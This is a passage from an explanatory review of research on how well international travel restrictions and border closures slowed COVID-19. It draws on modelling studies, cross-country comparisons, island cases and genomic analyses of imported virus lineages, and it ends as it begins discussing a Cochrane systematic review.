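By late April 2020 every country had restricted travel in some way, and the virus was already spreading locally in many of them. In *Effect of internationally imported cases on internal spread of COVID-19*, Russell, Wu and colleagues (2021) estimated how much imported cases still mattered in each country. They used flight data and estimates of infection levels around the world to calculate how many infected passengers would arrive on an average day without travel restrictions. They compared this number with each country's local infections, which they estimated by adjusting reported cases for infections that testing had missed.

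The researchers did this for May and September 2020, once with 2019 passenger numbers and once with lower numbers that reflected the expected fall in travel during the pandemic. The table shows the number of countries in each group. Countries in the last column are also counted in the one before it.

| Month and passenger numbers | Countries studied | Imports above 10% of infections | Imports 10% or less | Imports below 1% |
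|---|---|---|---|---|
| May, 2019 level | 136 | 102 | 34 | 4 |
| May, reduced level | 136 | 74 | 62 | 8 |
| September, 2019 level | 162 | 56 | 106 | 21 |
| September, reduced level | 162 | 37 | 125 | 44 |

If people had travelled as they did in 2019, imported cases would have made up more than 10% of infections in three-quarters of the countries in May, but in only about a third by September. LSHTM, whose researchers led the study, treats a share above 10% as a major influence on the local epidemic. Below 10% the effect is usually small, and below 1% it is almost undetectable.

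A small share can still matter when R is close to 1. Suppose that imported cases make up a share s of new infections. The remaining 1 − s are local infections, and their number equals R times the infections in the previous round. Total infections therefore change from one round to the next by a factor of

R/(1 − s).

If R is 0.97 and 5% of infections are imported, the growth factor is 1.02. The outbreak would shrink with local transmission alone, but imported cases make it grow until they account for only 3% of infections. The same 5% share would not change whether an epidemic grows or shrinks if R were 1.3, when it would grow even without imported cases, or 0.7, when it would shrink even with them.

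For this reason, Russell and colleagues also looked at which countries had an R between 0.95 and 1.05. In September, with reduced travel, imported cases made up less than 1% of infections in 44 countries. The 22 of these countries with an R outside that range were the least likely to benefit from travel restrictions. By contrast, New Zealand and China had so few local infections that the expected number of imported cases was similar to the number of local ones, and arrivals could have started a new wave.

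The 95% credible intervals are wide, running from 8 to 97 for the 44 countries and from 2 to 61 for the 22. The study is therefore better evidence for the general pattern than for what any one country should have done. It assumes that travellers are as likely to carry the virus as other people in the country they come from, which probably overstates the number of imported cases because people with symptoms are less likely to travel. But it counts only air passengers, so it may miss much of the spread between neighbouring countries with busy roads and railways.

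### Nordic borders in 2020

Shubin, Brustad and colleagues (2024) included those land routes in *The influence of cross-border mobility on the COVID-19 epidemic in Nordic countries*. They collected data on journeys by air, road, rail and ferry between Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, and estimated each country's infections and R over time from hospital admissions. Sweden had looser domestic restrictions than Finland and many more infections. In April 2020, Sweden had about 20 new infections a day per 10,000 people. The other three countries began the month with about five and soon had fewer than two.

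Despite this difference, travel accounted for few infections in Finland. Travel's share of new infections was close to zero until mid-May and peaked at 40% in June and July. At that time Finland had only about 0.1 new infections a day per 10,000 people, or about 55 a day in a population of 5.5 million. Travel accounted for about 22 of these. The model assumes that 2% of infected people need hospital care, so 22 infections a day would lead to roughly one hospital admission every two days. Travel's share peaked at 30% in Norway and 4% in Denmark. Sweden exported more infections than it imported until late August.

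Aalto University, where several of the researchers worked, described the overall effect of border traffic on Finland as "low in absolute terms". Tapio Ala-Nissilä, one of the study's authors, concluded that closing borders was "mostly not very well justified".

In the study's simulations, the effect of closing borders depended on when they closed. The researchers removed all border traffic from a chosen date, kept R as estimated, and followed infections for 50 days. Closing the borders in May or June greatly reduced infections in Finland and Norway. Closing them in July still had a significant effect, but after August the effect was minimal. In parts of the summer, local transmission was shrinking in both countries, but travel caused total infections to grow. Russell and colleagues had identified this situation, which occurs when R is near 1. Whether 22 extra infections a day mattered also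 depended on how many infections the government was willing to tolerate.

Shubin and colleagues find that cross-border travel matters when the receiving country has few new infections, the source country has many, and enough people travel between them. Closing borders can also backfire. From August, Denmark sent out more infections than it received, and in the model, closing its borders in the autumn would have left it slightly worse off.

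The study also estimates that from May to August, travellers arriving in Finland and Norway from other Nordic countries were more than 100 times as likely to be infectious as local residents. In Medical Xpress' *A predictive model for cross-border COVID spread* (2024), Mikko Kivelä, a co-author, gave a lower figure for travellers from Sweden to Finland, "over 10 times". On either estimate, random tests at the border would have found far more infections than the same number of tests elsewhere in the country. Testing arrivals could therefore have been worthwhile even if closing the border was not.

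### What the simulations leave out

Researchers cannot directly check a simulation without the restriction, because it describes events that never happened. Chinazzi and colleagues compared their results with the cases that Chinese provinces reported, and with exported cases after 23 January that they had not used to fit the model. The agreement was fairly good. But this comparison tests the simulation that included the Wuhan ban, and their estimate of the ban's effect also depends on the simulation without it.

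The simulations provide little evidence about how well people would comply with a restriction. Researchers can use phone data to estimate how much travel continued under a past ban. For example, Quilty and colleagues estimate that about 330,000 people left Wuhan in the five days after the ban began. For future restrictions, researchers must make assumptions. Chinazzi and colleagues assumed that travel limits would last until the end of June 2020, and warned that this might not be feasible. Shubin and colleagues set cross-border traffic to zero, whereas a real closure would normally let through returning citizens and lorry drivers. Their simulated closures may therefore prevent more infections than real ones would.

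Travellers may also find another route. Quilty and colleagues counted only direct journeys from Wuhan, so they missed people who stopped in another city, caught the virus there and then travelled on. Chinazzi and colleagues used data on where journeys begin and end, which include passengers who change planes. But these data describe ordinary travel in 2019, so they cannot show how many people would fly through a third country to avoid a ban. If many did, a restriction on one country would stop fewer infections than the model predicts.

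A simulation can isolate the added effect of a border policy by keeping R the same in both runs, but R might have changed under a different policy. Shubin and colleagues note that a closure may lead people to mix more because infections are low, or to mix less because they take the closure as a sign of danger. They ended the simulation after 50 days because they considered a fixed R unrealistic beyond that point.

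The same difficulty affects the studies of Wuhan, because China introduced travel bans, isolation and contact restrictions at almost the same time. Phone data can show that people in Beijing met less often after 23 January, but not whether they were obeying local rules or stayed at home because the closure of Wuhan frightened them. If the closure frightened them, the models' estimates of the effect of domestic controls include some of the effect of the travel ban.

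## Comparisons between places that did and did not restrict travel

Researchers can compare places that restricted travel with places that did not. This needs fewer assumptions about how the virus spreads than simulating an epidemic without travel restrictions, but governments did not choose their policies at random. Many closed schools, banned gatherings and restricted travel in the same week, so a later fall in infections could be due to any of these measures. Governments also tended to act when cases were rising. Infections take a week or two to appear in case counts, so the counts often kept rising after a restriction began, which can make a useful measure look harmful. Some of the places with the strictest borders were islands, which may receive fewer travellers even without restrictions.

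### Chinese cities in early 2020

*An investigation of transmission control measures during the first 50 days* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared 342 Chinese cities up to 19 February 2020. About 4.3 million people left Wuhan between 11 January and the travel ban on 23 January, and 262 cities had reported cases within 28 days. The researchers used each city's location, population and number of travellers from Wuhan to predict when the virus would reach it. After the ban began, the virus arrived an average of 2.9 days later than predicted (95% interval 2.5 to 3.3). Chinazzi and colleagues had also estimated a delay of about three days in their simulation. The true delay may have been somewhat longer if cities looked harder for cases after 23 January and so found their first ones sooner.

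The study compared the number of cases that cities reported in the first week of their outbreaks. Cities that had imposed emergency measures before finding any cases reported 13 on average, and cities that acted later reported about 21. Suspending buses and subways, closing entertainment venues and banning public gatherings were each associated with fewer cases, especially when cities acted early. Bans on travel between cities, which 219 cities imposed in addition to the Wuhan ban, were not associated with fewer cases. In Lai and colleagues' simulation, these bans had the smallest effect of the measures compared.

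Tian and colleagues suggest that the bans did little because cities imposed them in response to the virus's arrival. The bans' effect is also hard to separate from that of other measures, because all 136 cities that suspended public transport also closed venues and banned travel. Every city closed its schools and isolated patients, so comparing cities cannot show the effect of either measure.

The researchers also fitted an epidemic model to the case reports to estimate how many cases would have been confirmed outside Wuhan by 19 February under four policies.

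| Policy from 23 January | Confirmed cases outside Wuhan |
|---|---|
| No Wuhan travel ban or national emergency response | 744,000 |
| Wuhan travel ban only | 202,000 |
| National emergency response only | 199,000 |
| Both | 28,000 |

In this model, the Wuhan ban on its own prevents 542,000 cases, or 73% of the cases that would occur without it. When the emergency response is also in place, the ban prevents fewer cases (171,000) but a larger share of them (86%).

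Even the smaller figure is a much larger effect than Quilty and colleagues or Chinazzi and colleagues found, perhaps partly because their main estimates stop around 1 February, little more than a week after the ban began. But the larger estimate depends on how many infected people would have left Wuhan if the city had stayed open, which nobody could observe. Once the emergency response was fully in place, R in the model averaged 0.04, so an imported case led to almost no further infections. The extra cases must therefore be mostly travellers from Wuhan, or people infected in the first days of the response, when R was still about 2 or 3 in many provinces.

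Fang, Wang and Yang (2020), in *Human Mobility Restrictions and the Spread of the Novel Coronavirus*, estimated how much travel the Wuhan lockdown prevented. They used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in one group with the change over the same period in a similar group. This let them separate the lockdown's effect from the effects of the holiday and fear of the virus, which also changed how much people travelled. The lockdown reduced travel out of Wuhan by 56% and travel into it by 77%. Quilty and colleagues' figure of 93% for travel out of the city is higher partly because it covers the whole fall in travel, whatever the cause.

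The lockdown also reduced movement within Wuhan by 54%, so it was a strong domestic control as well as a travel ban. Slower spread in Wuhan would have meant fewer infected travellers even without the ban. Penn LDI's *Wuhan Lockdown Halted Spread of Coronavirus Across China*, a summary from the lead author's institute, credits the lockdown with a crucial role in reducing cases in other cities, but that effect reflects both the travel ban and the domestic controls.

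Fang and colleagues found that social distancing in 63 cities outside Hubei reduced the effect that arrivals from Hubei had on local spread. Similarly, *The effect of human mobility and control measures on the COVID-19 epidemic* found that travel from Wuhan explained the distribution of cases across China well at first, but less well after controls began, and that the number of new cases then started to shrink in most places.

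### Comparisons between countries

Haug, Geyrhofer and Londei (2020) ranked 46 kinds of government measure by their effect on R in 79 territories (countries and US states) during March and April 2020. They looked for agreement among four statistical and machine-learning methods, because using only one might attribute an effect to the wrong measure. Only six kinds of measure had a significant effect in all four. Border restrictions ranked third among these, behind cancelling small gatherings and closing schools. Estimates of the fall in R ranged from 0.06 to 0.23 for border restrictions, and from 0.22 to 0.35 for cancelling small gatherings.

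National lockdowns ranked last of the six, with a fall in R of 0.01 to 0.14. Haug and colleagues explain that many countries had already taken some of the steps that make up a lockdown, so the lockdown itself added little. A measure's rank therefore depends partly on what governments had already done. The agreement between the four methods is also weaker support than it may seem, because all four relied on similar assumptions, according to Johns Hopkins NCRC's *Ranking the effectiveness of worldwide COVID-19 government interventions*, an appraisal of the study.

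Liu, Morgenstern and colleagues (2021) found less support for border measures in *The impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions on SARS-CoV-2 transmission across 130 countries*. They examined how R changed within each country as it adopted or dropped 13 kinds of measure between January and June 2020, and repeated the analysis with different time lags, end dates and definitions of each measure. School closures and limits on movement inside a country were associated with a lower R in every version. The evidence linking international travel controls to a lower R was weak, and the procedure for choosing which measures to keep in the model usually dropped them.

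Liu and colleagues tested which measures countries tended to adopt together. When they counted measures at any level of effort, all 13 fell into two clusters. If two measures start at the same time, the model may assign the effect of both to one and drop the other, so a dropped measure may still be effective. Contact tracing also had only weak support, and in some versions of the model it was associated with a higher R, perhaps because tracing finds more cases.

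Shiraef, Friesen and colleagues (2022), in *Did border closures slow SARS-CoV-2?*, studied border closures specifically, using a database their team compiled by hand from government policies. The analysis covers 185 countries from January 2020 to April 2021 and matches each country that closed its border with countries that had the same closure history over the previous three weeks but did not close theirs. It also adjusts for wealth, age, testing, domestic lockdowns and other differences. The outcome is the weekly change in new cases per person, on a scale that limits the influence of extreme values. A negative number in the table means case growth slowed relative to the comparison countries.

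| Measure | Matched cases | Effect after two weeks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter domestic lockdown | 191 | −0.67 | −1.11 to −0.22 |
| Partial border closure | 535 | −0.04 | −0.34 to 0.23 |
| Complete border closure | 204 | 0.21 | −0.25 to 0.70 |
| Complete closure, essential travel only | 23 | −0.45 | −1.13 to 0.21 |
| Complete closure, islands only | 47 | 0.73 | −0.25 to 1.88 |

Only the lockdown estimate is clearly different from zero. A "complete" closure here means a ban on all foreigners, usually with exceptions for groups such as workers. Returning citizens could still bring the virus home, and Shiraef and colleagues suggest that some closures may have prompted a rush of them. Closures that allowed only essential travel had a more promising estimate, but there were too few to tell whether they worked.

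Matching did not fully solve the problem of timing. Of the closures that exempted citizens, 60% began in the two weeks from 15 March 2020, so few similar countries still had open borders for comparison. Cases were also rising significantly before lockdowns but not before border closures. Some of those surges might have slowed without lockdowns, which would make lockdowns look more effective than they were.

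Poirier, Rogers Van Katwyk and colleagues (2023), in *Quasi-experimental evaluation of national border closures on COVID-19 transmission*, studied border closures in 166 countries during the first 22 weeks of the pandemic and found some benefit. They compared the trend in R before and after each country's closure. Of the 103 countries that fully closed their borders, R fell relative to the earlier trend in 41, rose in 28 and showed no clear change in 34. Results for closures aimed at particular countries were split almost evenly. Closures that began after 21 March were less likely to help.

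A separate matching analysis estimated that a total closure lowered R by about 1.2, half of an initial R of 2.4. This is more than three times the largest effect that Haug and colleagues found for any measure. Poirier and colleagues warn against taking the size literally. They treat a closure as a social signal that may strengthen other measures, and argue that its effect "can never be fully disentangled" from the effects of those measures. The estimate is therefore closer to the combined effect of several measures than to the added effect of a border restriction.

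Two of the study's checks support this reading. R fell by almost the same amount after total closures in countries that quarantined travellers (0.82) and countries that did not (0.84). If closures worked mainly by stopping infected arrivals, they should have reduced R less where quarantine was already stopping some of those infections. When the researchers repeated the trend analysis with false closure dates, the apparent effect shrank by 56%, so nearly half of it remained without a closure. On the other hand, the matching results changed little when the researchers also matched countries on domestic measures such as workplace closures and stay-at-home orders.

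### Why the country studies disagree

The studies did not all measure the same thing. Haug and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both estimated effects on R, which border restrictions do little to change directly. But R can appear to fall after a closure if researchers count imported cases as local infections when they calculate it. They then get the growth factor from the previous section, R/(1 − s), instead of R, where s is the imported share of new infections. With a true R of 1.2 and 10% of infections imported, the apparent R is 1.33. A closure that stopped every imported case would lower the apparent R by 0.13, within Haug and colleagues' range, even though local transmission stayed the same. With only 1% of infections imported, the fall would be about 0.01, too small for most studies to detect. Studies of different countries and months could therefore reach different results even if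 border closures blocked the same share of infected travellers everywhere.

The definition of a border measure also varied. Liu and colleagues used a policy database that, according to Shiraef and colleagues, did not distinguish precisely between closing a border and screening people who crossed it. In one analysis, Liu and colleagues counted any border effort, which would dilute the effect of real closures. When they counted only the strictest level, they still found only weak evidence of an effect, so the definition cannot fully explain the result.

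How each study handled measures adopted together probably matters most. Haug and colleagues' methods divided the estimated effect among the measures, while Liu and colleagues' procedure could assign all of it to one measure in a cluster. Shiraef and colleagues adjusted for domestic lockdowns, and their near-zero estimate for partial border closures is the most direct evidence in this group on whether border restrictions add to the effect of domestic controls. Its interval is still consistent with a modest benefit. Haug and colleagues' result is weaker evidence of a benefit because it comes from two months when most governments were adopting many measures at once. They suggest studying later periods, when governments lifted and reimposed measures one or a few at a time.

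All of these studies would miss a border closure's most valuable result, preventing an outbreak altogether. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers can estimate R only where an outbreak already exists. A country that closes its border before it has any cases, and never gets one, has no fall in infections to measure.

### Islands and other places that kept the virus out

New Zealand closed its border to almost all foreigners on 19 March 2020 and began a strict national lockdown six days later. From April, returning residents had to spend two weeks in quarantine facilities. The lockdown ended local transmission, which closing the border could not have done because the virus was already in the country. Border controls then became the main protection against a new epidemic, as epidemic theory predicts, and kept infections rare while people returned to nearly normal life.

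Australia followed a similar policy, with border closures between several states and hotel quarantine for arrivals. In mid-2020 the virus escaped from quarantine hotels in Melbourne, and the city spent almost four months under lockdown to eliminate it again. Australia still needed strong domestic controls when its border controls failed.

Canada's four Atlantic provinces used border restrictions more selectively. From July to November 2020, their residents could travel among them without isolating, but most people arriving from elsewhere had to isolate for two weeks. This policy fits Shubin and colleagues' finding that travel matters most when people go from a place with many infections to one with few.

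These places combined border controls with quarantine and strict domestic measures, so we can't tell from their success exactly how much the border controls contributed. But once they had eliminated the disease, only imported cases could start new outbreaks, so the border controls must have prevented some outbreaks.

Some small countries avoided the virus for months without first having to eliminate it. *Countries with delayed COVID-19 introduction* (Li, Jones and colleagues, 2021) examined the 24 countries that had reported no cases by 30 March 2020. Fourteen were small island states, mostly in the Pacific. All 24 had at least two border measures, such as entry screening, quarantine or travel restrictions. But only nine reported being able to test for the virus themselves, so some of the others may have had undetected cases.

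Isolation may also explain much of the delay. Li and colleagues used an index that ranks countries by their international flows of people, trade, money and information. Among countries that reported cases, each step down the ranking was associated with a first case about a quarter of a day later. The first case in a country 100 places lower would therefore be expected about 23 days later, whatever its border policy. Isolation is a less complete explanation for the Cook Islands, which normally receive about ten visitors a year per resident, and Palau, which receives about five. Their populations are small, though, so the total number of travellers was modest.

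Several factors may explain why Shiraef and colleagues found no benefit for islands. They note that the virus had entered several island nations before the borders closed. They also followed each country for only five weeks after a closure, whereas New Zealand's main benefit came over the following year and a half. Their estimate for islands has a wide interval, and it averages countries that eliminated the virus with countries that never tried.

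The contrast is clearer in the influenza pandemic of 1918–19. American Samoa quarantined arriving ships and had no influenza deaths. In neighbouring Western Samoa, influenza arrived on a ship from Auckland and killed about a fifth of the population. Poor medical care may have increased the death toll in Western Samoa, but it cannot explain why American Samoa had no deaths. Shiraef and colleagues cite a review in which four islands with strict border controls had less influenza and fewer deaths than islands without them, but they note that the reviewers rated the evidence as very low quality.

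*Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2017), published before COVID-19, estimates what closing the border in a pandemic would be worth to New Zealand. It models an influenza pandemic half as deadly as that of 1918, which would kill about 12,400 people. Closing the border for 26 weeks, followed by a gradual recovery in tourism, would bring a net benefit of NZ$9.3 billion if it kept the virus out completely. If the virus got in and the closure reduced cases and deaths by only 10%, the country would have a net loss of NZ$3.7 billion. With these figures, closing the border is worthwhile on average if it has at least a 28% chance of keeping the virus out. For a pandemic ten times as deadly, even the failed closure would bring a net benefit of NZ$6.9 billion. But the model does not include domestic controls, which would reduce the number of deaths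 a closure could prevent.

### Travel levels and harm in earlier pandemics

Clemens and Ginn (2020), in *Global Mobility and the Threat of Pandemics*, asked whether countries with less international travel suffered less in the influenza pandemics that began in 1889, 1918, 1957 and 2009. They measured travel before each pandemic, so governments could not have set travel levels in response to cases. This avoids one of the main problems with the COVID-19 studies.

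Countries with half as much travel before a pandemic saw the virus arrive one to two weeks later, and countries with 90% less travel saw it arrive one to two months later. Neither group had detectably fewer deaths. In 1918, later arrival was associated with greater harm, and in 2009, more travel was associated with less harm. Countries with many travellers may have had better health care, and the travel itself probably did not protect anyone.

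These delays are longer than simple theory predicts. Clemens and Ginn derive the same delay formula given earlier for a partial border closure. At the growth rate they use for influenza, it predicts a delay of about four days for a 50% reduction in travel and 13 days for a 90% reduction. The observed delays may be longer because countries with little travel are also remote in other ways, so the virus reaches them only after spreading through several other places.

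Clemens and Ginn state that they did not study emergency closures, so their results do not contradict the experience of New Zealand or American Samoa. They compared countries with more and less travel. The virus eventually reached almost all of these countries, and it was no less deadly when it arrived a few weeks later. New Zealand kept COVID-19 rare for well over a year, until most adults had received a vaccine. To do this, it had to stop or quarantine nearly every infected traveller.

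## What virus genomes show about imported cases

A positive test shows that someone is infected, but not where they caught the virus, and health officials often don't know whether the person travelled recently. McCrone, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Context-specific emergence and growth of the SARS-CoV-2 Delta variant*, had travel histories for only 1.4% of the English samples they studied. Case counts therefore mix imported infections with local ones. Researchers can separate the two by comparing the genomes of viruses from different patients.

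### How researchers count introductions

The virus occasionally makes copying errors as it spreads, and people pass these mutations on to anyone they infect. Two samples that share an unusual mutation probably descend from the same earlier infection. Software uses shared mutations to arrange samples in a family tree and sampling dates to estimate when the branches split.

An introduction is a point where a branch of the tree crosses into the country from abroad. Suppose a laboratory sequences five Swiss samples. Three share a mutation found nowhere else, and each of the other two matches a different group of Italian samples. This suggests three introductions, one of which spread within Switzerland. A case count would show only five infections. The number of introductions measures imports, and each branch's later growth measures local transmission. Researchers can therefore estimate R without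 mistaking a fall in imports for a fall in local spread, an error that affects some of the country comparisons in the previous section.

Introductions are hard to count from genomes, mainly because the virus mutates only about once every two weeks, while an infected person typically infects others within about five days. People several steps apart in a chain of infection can therefore carry identical viruses. If the same genome turns up in Milan and in ten patients in Zurich, the virus may have crossed the border once and then spread, or crossed ten times. Researchers often make two estimates of introductions, one assuming that most such matches reflect local spread and the other that most are separate arrivals.

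### Switzerland and Canada in 2020

*Swiss public health measures associated with reduced SARS-CoV-2 transmission using genome data* (Nadeau, Vaughan and colleagues, 2022) analysed 5,520 Swiss genomes collected up to 1 December 2020. It found 557 introductions under the first assumption and 2,284 under the second. Switzerland restricted travel from Italy on 13 March 2020 and from the rest of the world on 16 March. It began a partial lockdown on 17 March and reopened its borders to much of Europe on 15 June.

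To estimate the effect of the closure, the researchers assumed that introductions would otherwise have kept following case numbers in Italy, France, Germany and Austria. Introductions were 86–98% lower than this projection. Over the same days, R fell from 2.2–3.5 in the week of 9 March to 0.3–0.4 a week later.

The two falls are similar in proportion, but their effects on infections differ greatly. If Switzerland had only closed its borders, R would have stayed above 2 and the epidemic would have kept growing. With R at 0.3 or 0.4, each imported case would have led to only 0.4 to 0.7 local infections on average, by the 1/(1 − R) formula.

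Figures from Nadeau and colleagues allow a rough calculation of how many infections the closure prevented, which they did not estimate themselves. They estimated about 7,000 or 79,000 prevented introductions, depending on how they counted. If R had stayed at its lockdown level, these introductions would have led to roughly 5,000 or 34,000 local infections. The true number is probably higher, because R rose again as the lockdown eased. But many people would have cancelled trips even with open borders, so the closure caused only part of the fall in introductions.

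The Swiss genomes also provide evidence on contact tracing. In summer 2020, transmission within a newly introduced lineage (the infections descended from one introduction) slowed by 35–63% after a laboratory sampled its first case. Nadeau and colleagues found no such slowdown in autumn, when there were too many cases for the contact tracers to handle. This fits the simulation by Vattiato and colleagues, in which contact tracing fails above a certain number of cases.

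Canada barred most foreigners in stages, adding travellers from the United States last, on 21 March 2020. McLaughlin, Montoya and colleagues (2022), in *Genomic epidemiology of the first two waves of SARS-CoV-2 in Canada*, measured how imports changed by counting only introductions that led to further sampled cases. These peaked at 58.5 a week just after the ban and fell by about 90% within four weeks. The ban was not the only cause, because Canada also told returning travellers to isolate for two weeks and many people stopped travelling.

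By 21 March, however, about 233 such lineages had already entered the country. After the ban, between one and 12.5 new ones still arrived each week until August. Truck drivers and transport crews, who were exempt from quarantine, made up about half of all arrivals after April. Lineages that arrived in summer caused the largest share of second-wave cases. That wave peaked at 3,555 diagnosed cases a day in January 2021, up from 1,108 in the first, although changes in testing may explain some of the difference.

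Blocking the summer arrivals might not have prevented the second wave, because some large lineages from the first wave were still spreading in autumn and might have infected many of the same people. Genomes can show which introduction an infection descends from, but not whether the person would otherwise have caught the virus from someone else. This limitation matters less for a new, more contagious variant, which can't spread in a country until someone brings it in.

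Quarantine may have prevented some large outbreaks. *A small number of early introductions seeded widespread transmission of SARS-CoV-2*, a study of Québec, estimated that the virus had entered the province about 600 times by June 2020. Canadians who returned in later mass repatriations started no lineage with more than 50 sequenced cases, probably because they had to quarantine.

### Delta and Omicron in England

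McCrone and colleagues studied how Delta, a more contagious variant first detected in India, reached England in spring 2021. They used 93,649 genomes, 52,992 of them from England, and found that the variant had entered England at least 1,458 times. From 23 April, people arriving from India had to quarantine in hotels.

Hotel quarantine reduced spread from infected travellers. The share of introductions from India that led to detectable onward transmission fell from 37.7% in the three weeks before the rule to 26.9% in the three weeks after it. The share stayed at about 50% for other countries, whose travellers the rule did not cover. This makes it more likely that quarantine caused the fall. The system still had gaps. Until June, for example, travellers bound for quarantine could mix with other passengers at Heathrow, London's main airport.

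But 84% of the English Delta genomes descended from introductions before 23 April. Stopping every later introduction could therefore have prevented at most about 16% of the Delta infections in the sample, which runs to mid-June. McCrone and colleagues also examined why Delta displaced the earlier Alpha variant faster in some areas than in others. Local movement was the best predictor, and adding the number of introductions did not improve the model. England was relaxing its domestic restrictions at the time, including those on indoor dining from 17 May.

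The figures for Omicron BA.1, which spread around the world in late 2021, are more extreme. Tsui, McCrone and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic assessment of invasion dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1*, analysed 115,622 genomes, including 48,748 from England, and found at least 6,455 introductions into England by the end of January 2022. Only 399, about 6%, occurred before 15 December, but they led to about 80% of reported infections. Blocking every introduction from 15 December would therefore have prevented 94% of introductions but at most 20% of infections by the end of January.

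Early introductions matter more than later ones because they have longer to grow. If infections double every three days, a lineage that arrives 15 days before another will be 32 times as large while both are growing. Once enough early lineages are established, thousands of later introductions add little to the epidemic.

### Restrictions that came late or covered the wrong countries

The UK restricted travel from southern Africa on 26 November 2021, four days after scientists there reported Omicron. By then, 29 of the 399 early lineages had reached England, including six of the eight largest. Those eight accounted for more than 60% of the English genomes. The government could hardly have acted much faster after the report, so most of the delay came before it, while the variant was spreading undetected.

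Omicron was also spreading elsewhere in Europe by then. *Investigation of an international water polo tournament in Czechia* traced infections among Belgian, Swiss and German players to the tournament, held on 12–14 November. The genomes showed no direct link to infections from South Africa, and the variant was already circulating in the players' home countries.

Introductions of Omicron BA.1 into England kept rising roughly exponentially during the three weeks of restrictions, when about 370 of the early lineages arrived. Most of the first introductions came from South Africa, but by early December many came from other countries that had their own outbreaks and more flights to England. When the UK announced its restrictions, only four countries had shared BA.1 genomes, so officials had little basis for choosing a better list of countries to restrict. Tsui and colleagues did not estimate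 how many infections the restrictions prevented, and introductions might have risen faster without them.

Gangavarapu, Abdo and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptic spread of SARS-CoV-2 undermined targeted travel restrictions*, found similar problems in Iraq. The country banned travel from India on 27 April 2021, but Delta had probably arrived in early February. Seven of the 19 introductions the researchers identified came through other countries in Western Asia. Among countries with good sequencing and many travellers from the places where the variants were first detected, half restricted travel more than a month after Delta first arrived, and ten days or more after Omicron did. Fear of travel bans may lengthen such delays by discouraging countries from reporting new variants.

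### Evidence that some country bans worked

The newest Canadian study is more favourable to bans on particular countries. McLaughlin, Montoya and colleagues (2025), in *Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions*, estimated how many introductions each ban prevented and then simulated the outbreaks those introductions would have started.

| Ban | Introductions prevented | Diagnosed cases prevented | Compared with cases of that variant that occurred |
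|---|---|---|---|
| Flights from the UK (Alpha), 17 days | 97 | 265,000 | 86% |
| Flights from India (Delta), five months | 903 | 701,000 | 140% |
| Foreigners from southern Africa (Omicron), 22 days | 10 | 664 | Below 0.1% |

The ban on flights from India clearly reduced introductions. New lineages from India fell from 19 a week to fewer than three a week within four weeks. But travellers could still enter through a third country if they tested negative, and by late June more Delta lineages were arriving from the United States and Europe than from India. In the Omicron wave, the United States was the main source from early on, so a ban on travel from southern Africa could do little to reduce introductions.

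The estimates of prevented cases are much less certain. Canada had at least 672 introductions of Alpha, so another 97 would have been an increase of about 14%, yet the model predicts 86% more cases. This is partly because early introductions cause more infections than later ones. But the model also assumes that additional outbreaks do not compete with others for people to infect, and that governments do not respond to rising cases with stricter measures. McLaughlin and colleagues therefore describe their totals as upper bounds. For Delta, the low end of their interval is about 69,000 cases, a tenth of the main estimate.

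The India ban may still have had a smaller benefit. Canada was vaccinating quickly in spring 2021, and by May at least half of adults in most provinces had received a first dose. Delaying Delta while more people became immune could have prevented some infections altogether. Canada also limited social gatherings, which made each introduction less likely to start a large outbreak. With those limits in place, the ban may have prevented fewer infections, but it had a better chance of keeping Delta rare until more people were vaccinated.

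### Comparison with the simulations

The genome studies support the simulations' main result, that travel restrictions can greatly reduce imported cases but do much less to reduce infections once the virus is spreading locally. They also support the finding that early bans on travel from China slowed the virus's spread between countries. *New Phylogenetic Models Incorporating Interval-Specific Dispersal Dynamics Improve Inference of Disease Spread* estimated that the virus's movement between regions slowed around 2 February 2020, by which time 34 countries had banned air travel with China.

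In *Importation of Alpha and Delta variants during the SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in Switzerland*, Reichmuth, Hodcroft and Althaus (2023) counted introductions from virus genomes, entered them into an epidemic model, and simulated what would have happened with fewer. With 25%, 50% and 75% fewer introductions, Alpha made up half of Swiss infections 4, 10 and 19 days later. For Delta, the delays were 3, 6 and 14 days. Closing the border after the international warning about either variant would have gained only a few days.

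These delays closely match the formula given earlier for a partial border closure, which predicts that a 75% cut delays an epidemic twice as long as a 50% cut. The model and the formula both assume exponential growth, so the match is not independent proof of the formula. The number and dates of the introductions come from the genomes, whereas earlier simulations relied on estimates from travel data.

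The Canadian results also point to a weakness in short simulations, such as the 50-day ones Shubin and colleagues ran for the Nordic countries. In Canada, lineages that arrived in July 2020 were among the most common several months later, so a 50-day simulation would miss most of their effect.

### Missing genomes and uncertain dates

All these estimates depend on which infections laboratories sequenced. England sequenced about half of its positive tests during Delta's arrival, while countries in Western Asia sequenced less than 1% of their cases in 2021. The Iraqi study had only 535 genomes, all from one northern city. If a source country shares few genomes, viruses that came from it may appear on the tree to have come from a better-sampled country.

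When few viruses are sampled abroad, similar viruses that travellers bring in separately can also look like a single local lineage that was introduced once. One branch of Delta, AY.4, contained 42,445 genomes, and McCrone and colleagues think it entered England many times. Contact tracing records showed that 201 people with AY.4 had recently travelled abroad.

This error affects dates as well as counts. When the tree merges several introductions, it assigns all their descendants to the earliest one. The studies may therefore overstate the share of infections that began before a restriction and understate what the restriction could have prevented. Both English studies checked their results against separate records of infected travellers and found broadly similar timing. The restrictions therefore probably came late, but the 84% and 80% figures are less certain than they look.

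Sampling at home can cause the opposite error. In the simulation by Reichmuth and colleagues, Alpha became dominant in Switzerland four to six weeks later than it really did. This may be because Swiss laboratories were sequencing only about 2% of cases when Alpha arrived and missed some of the first introductions. Chance may also have contributed, since a single early superspreading event can move an epidemic forward by weeks.

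## What systematic reviews concluded, and what health law did with it

A systematic review gathers the studies on a question by a fixed procedure and grades how trustworthy they are. In 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked a team of researchers to review border measures against COVID-19. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of health evidence, released their updated review, *International travel-related control measures to contain the COVID-19 pandemic* (Burns, Movsisyan and colleagues, 2021). The review covers research available by 13 November 2020, before the Delta and Omicron waves.

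### Why Cochrane rated the evidence "very low"

Of the review's 62 studies, 49 are models and 13 are observational, meaning they use data on real travellers. All 31 studies of reducing or stopping cross-border travel are models. The observational studies cover only screening and quarantine.

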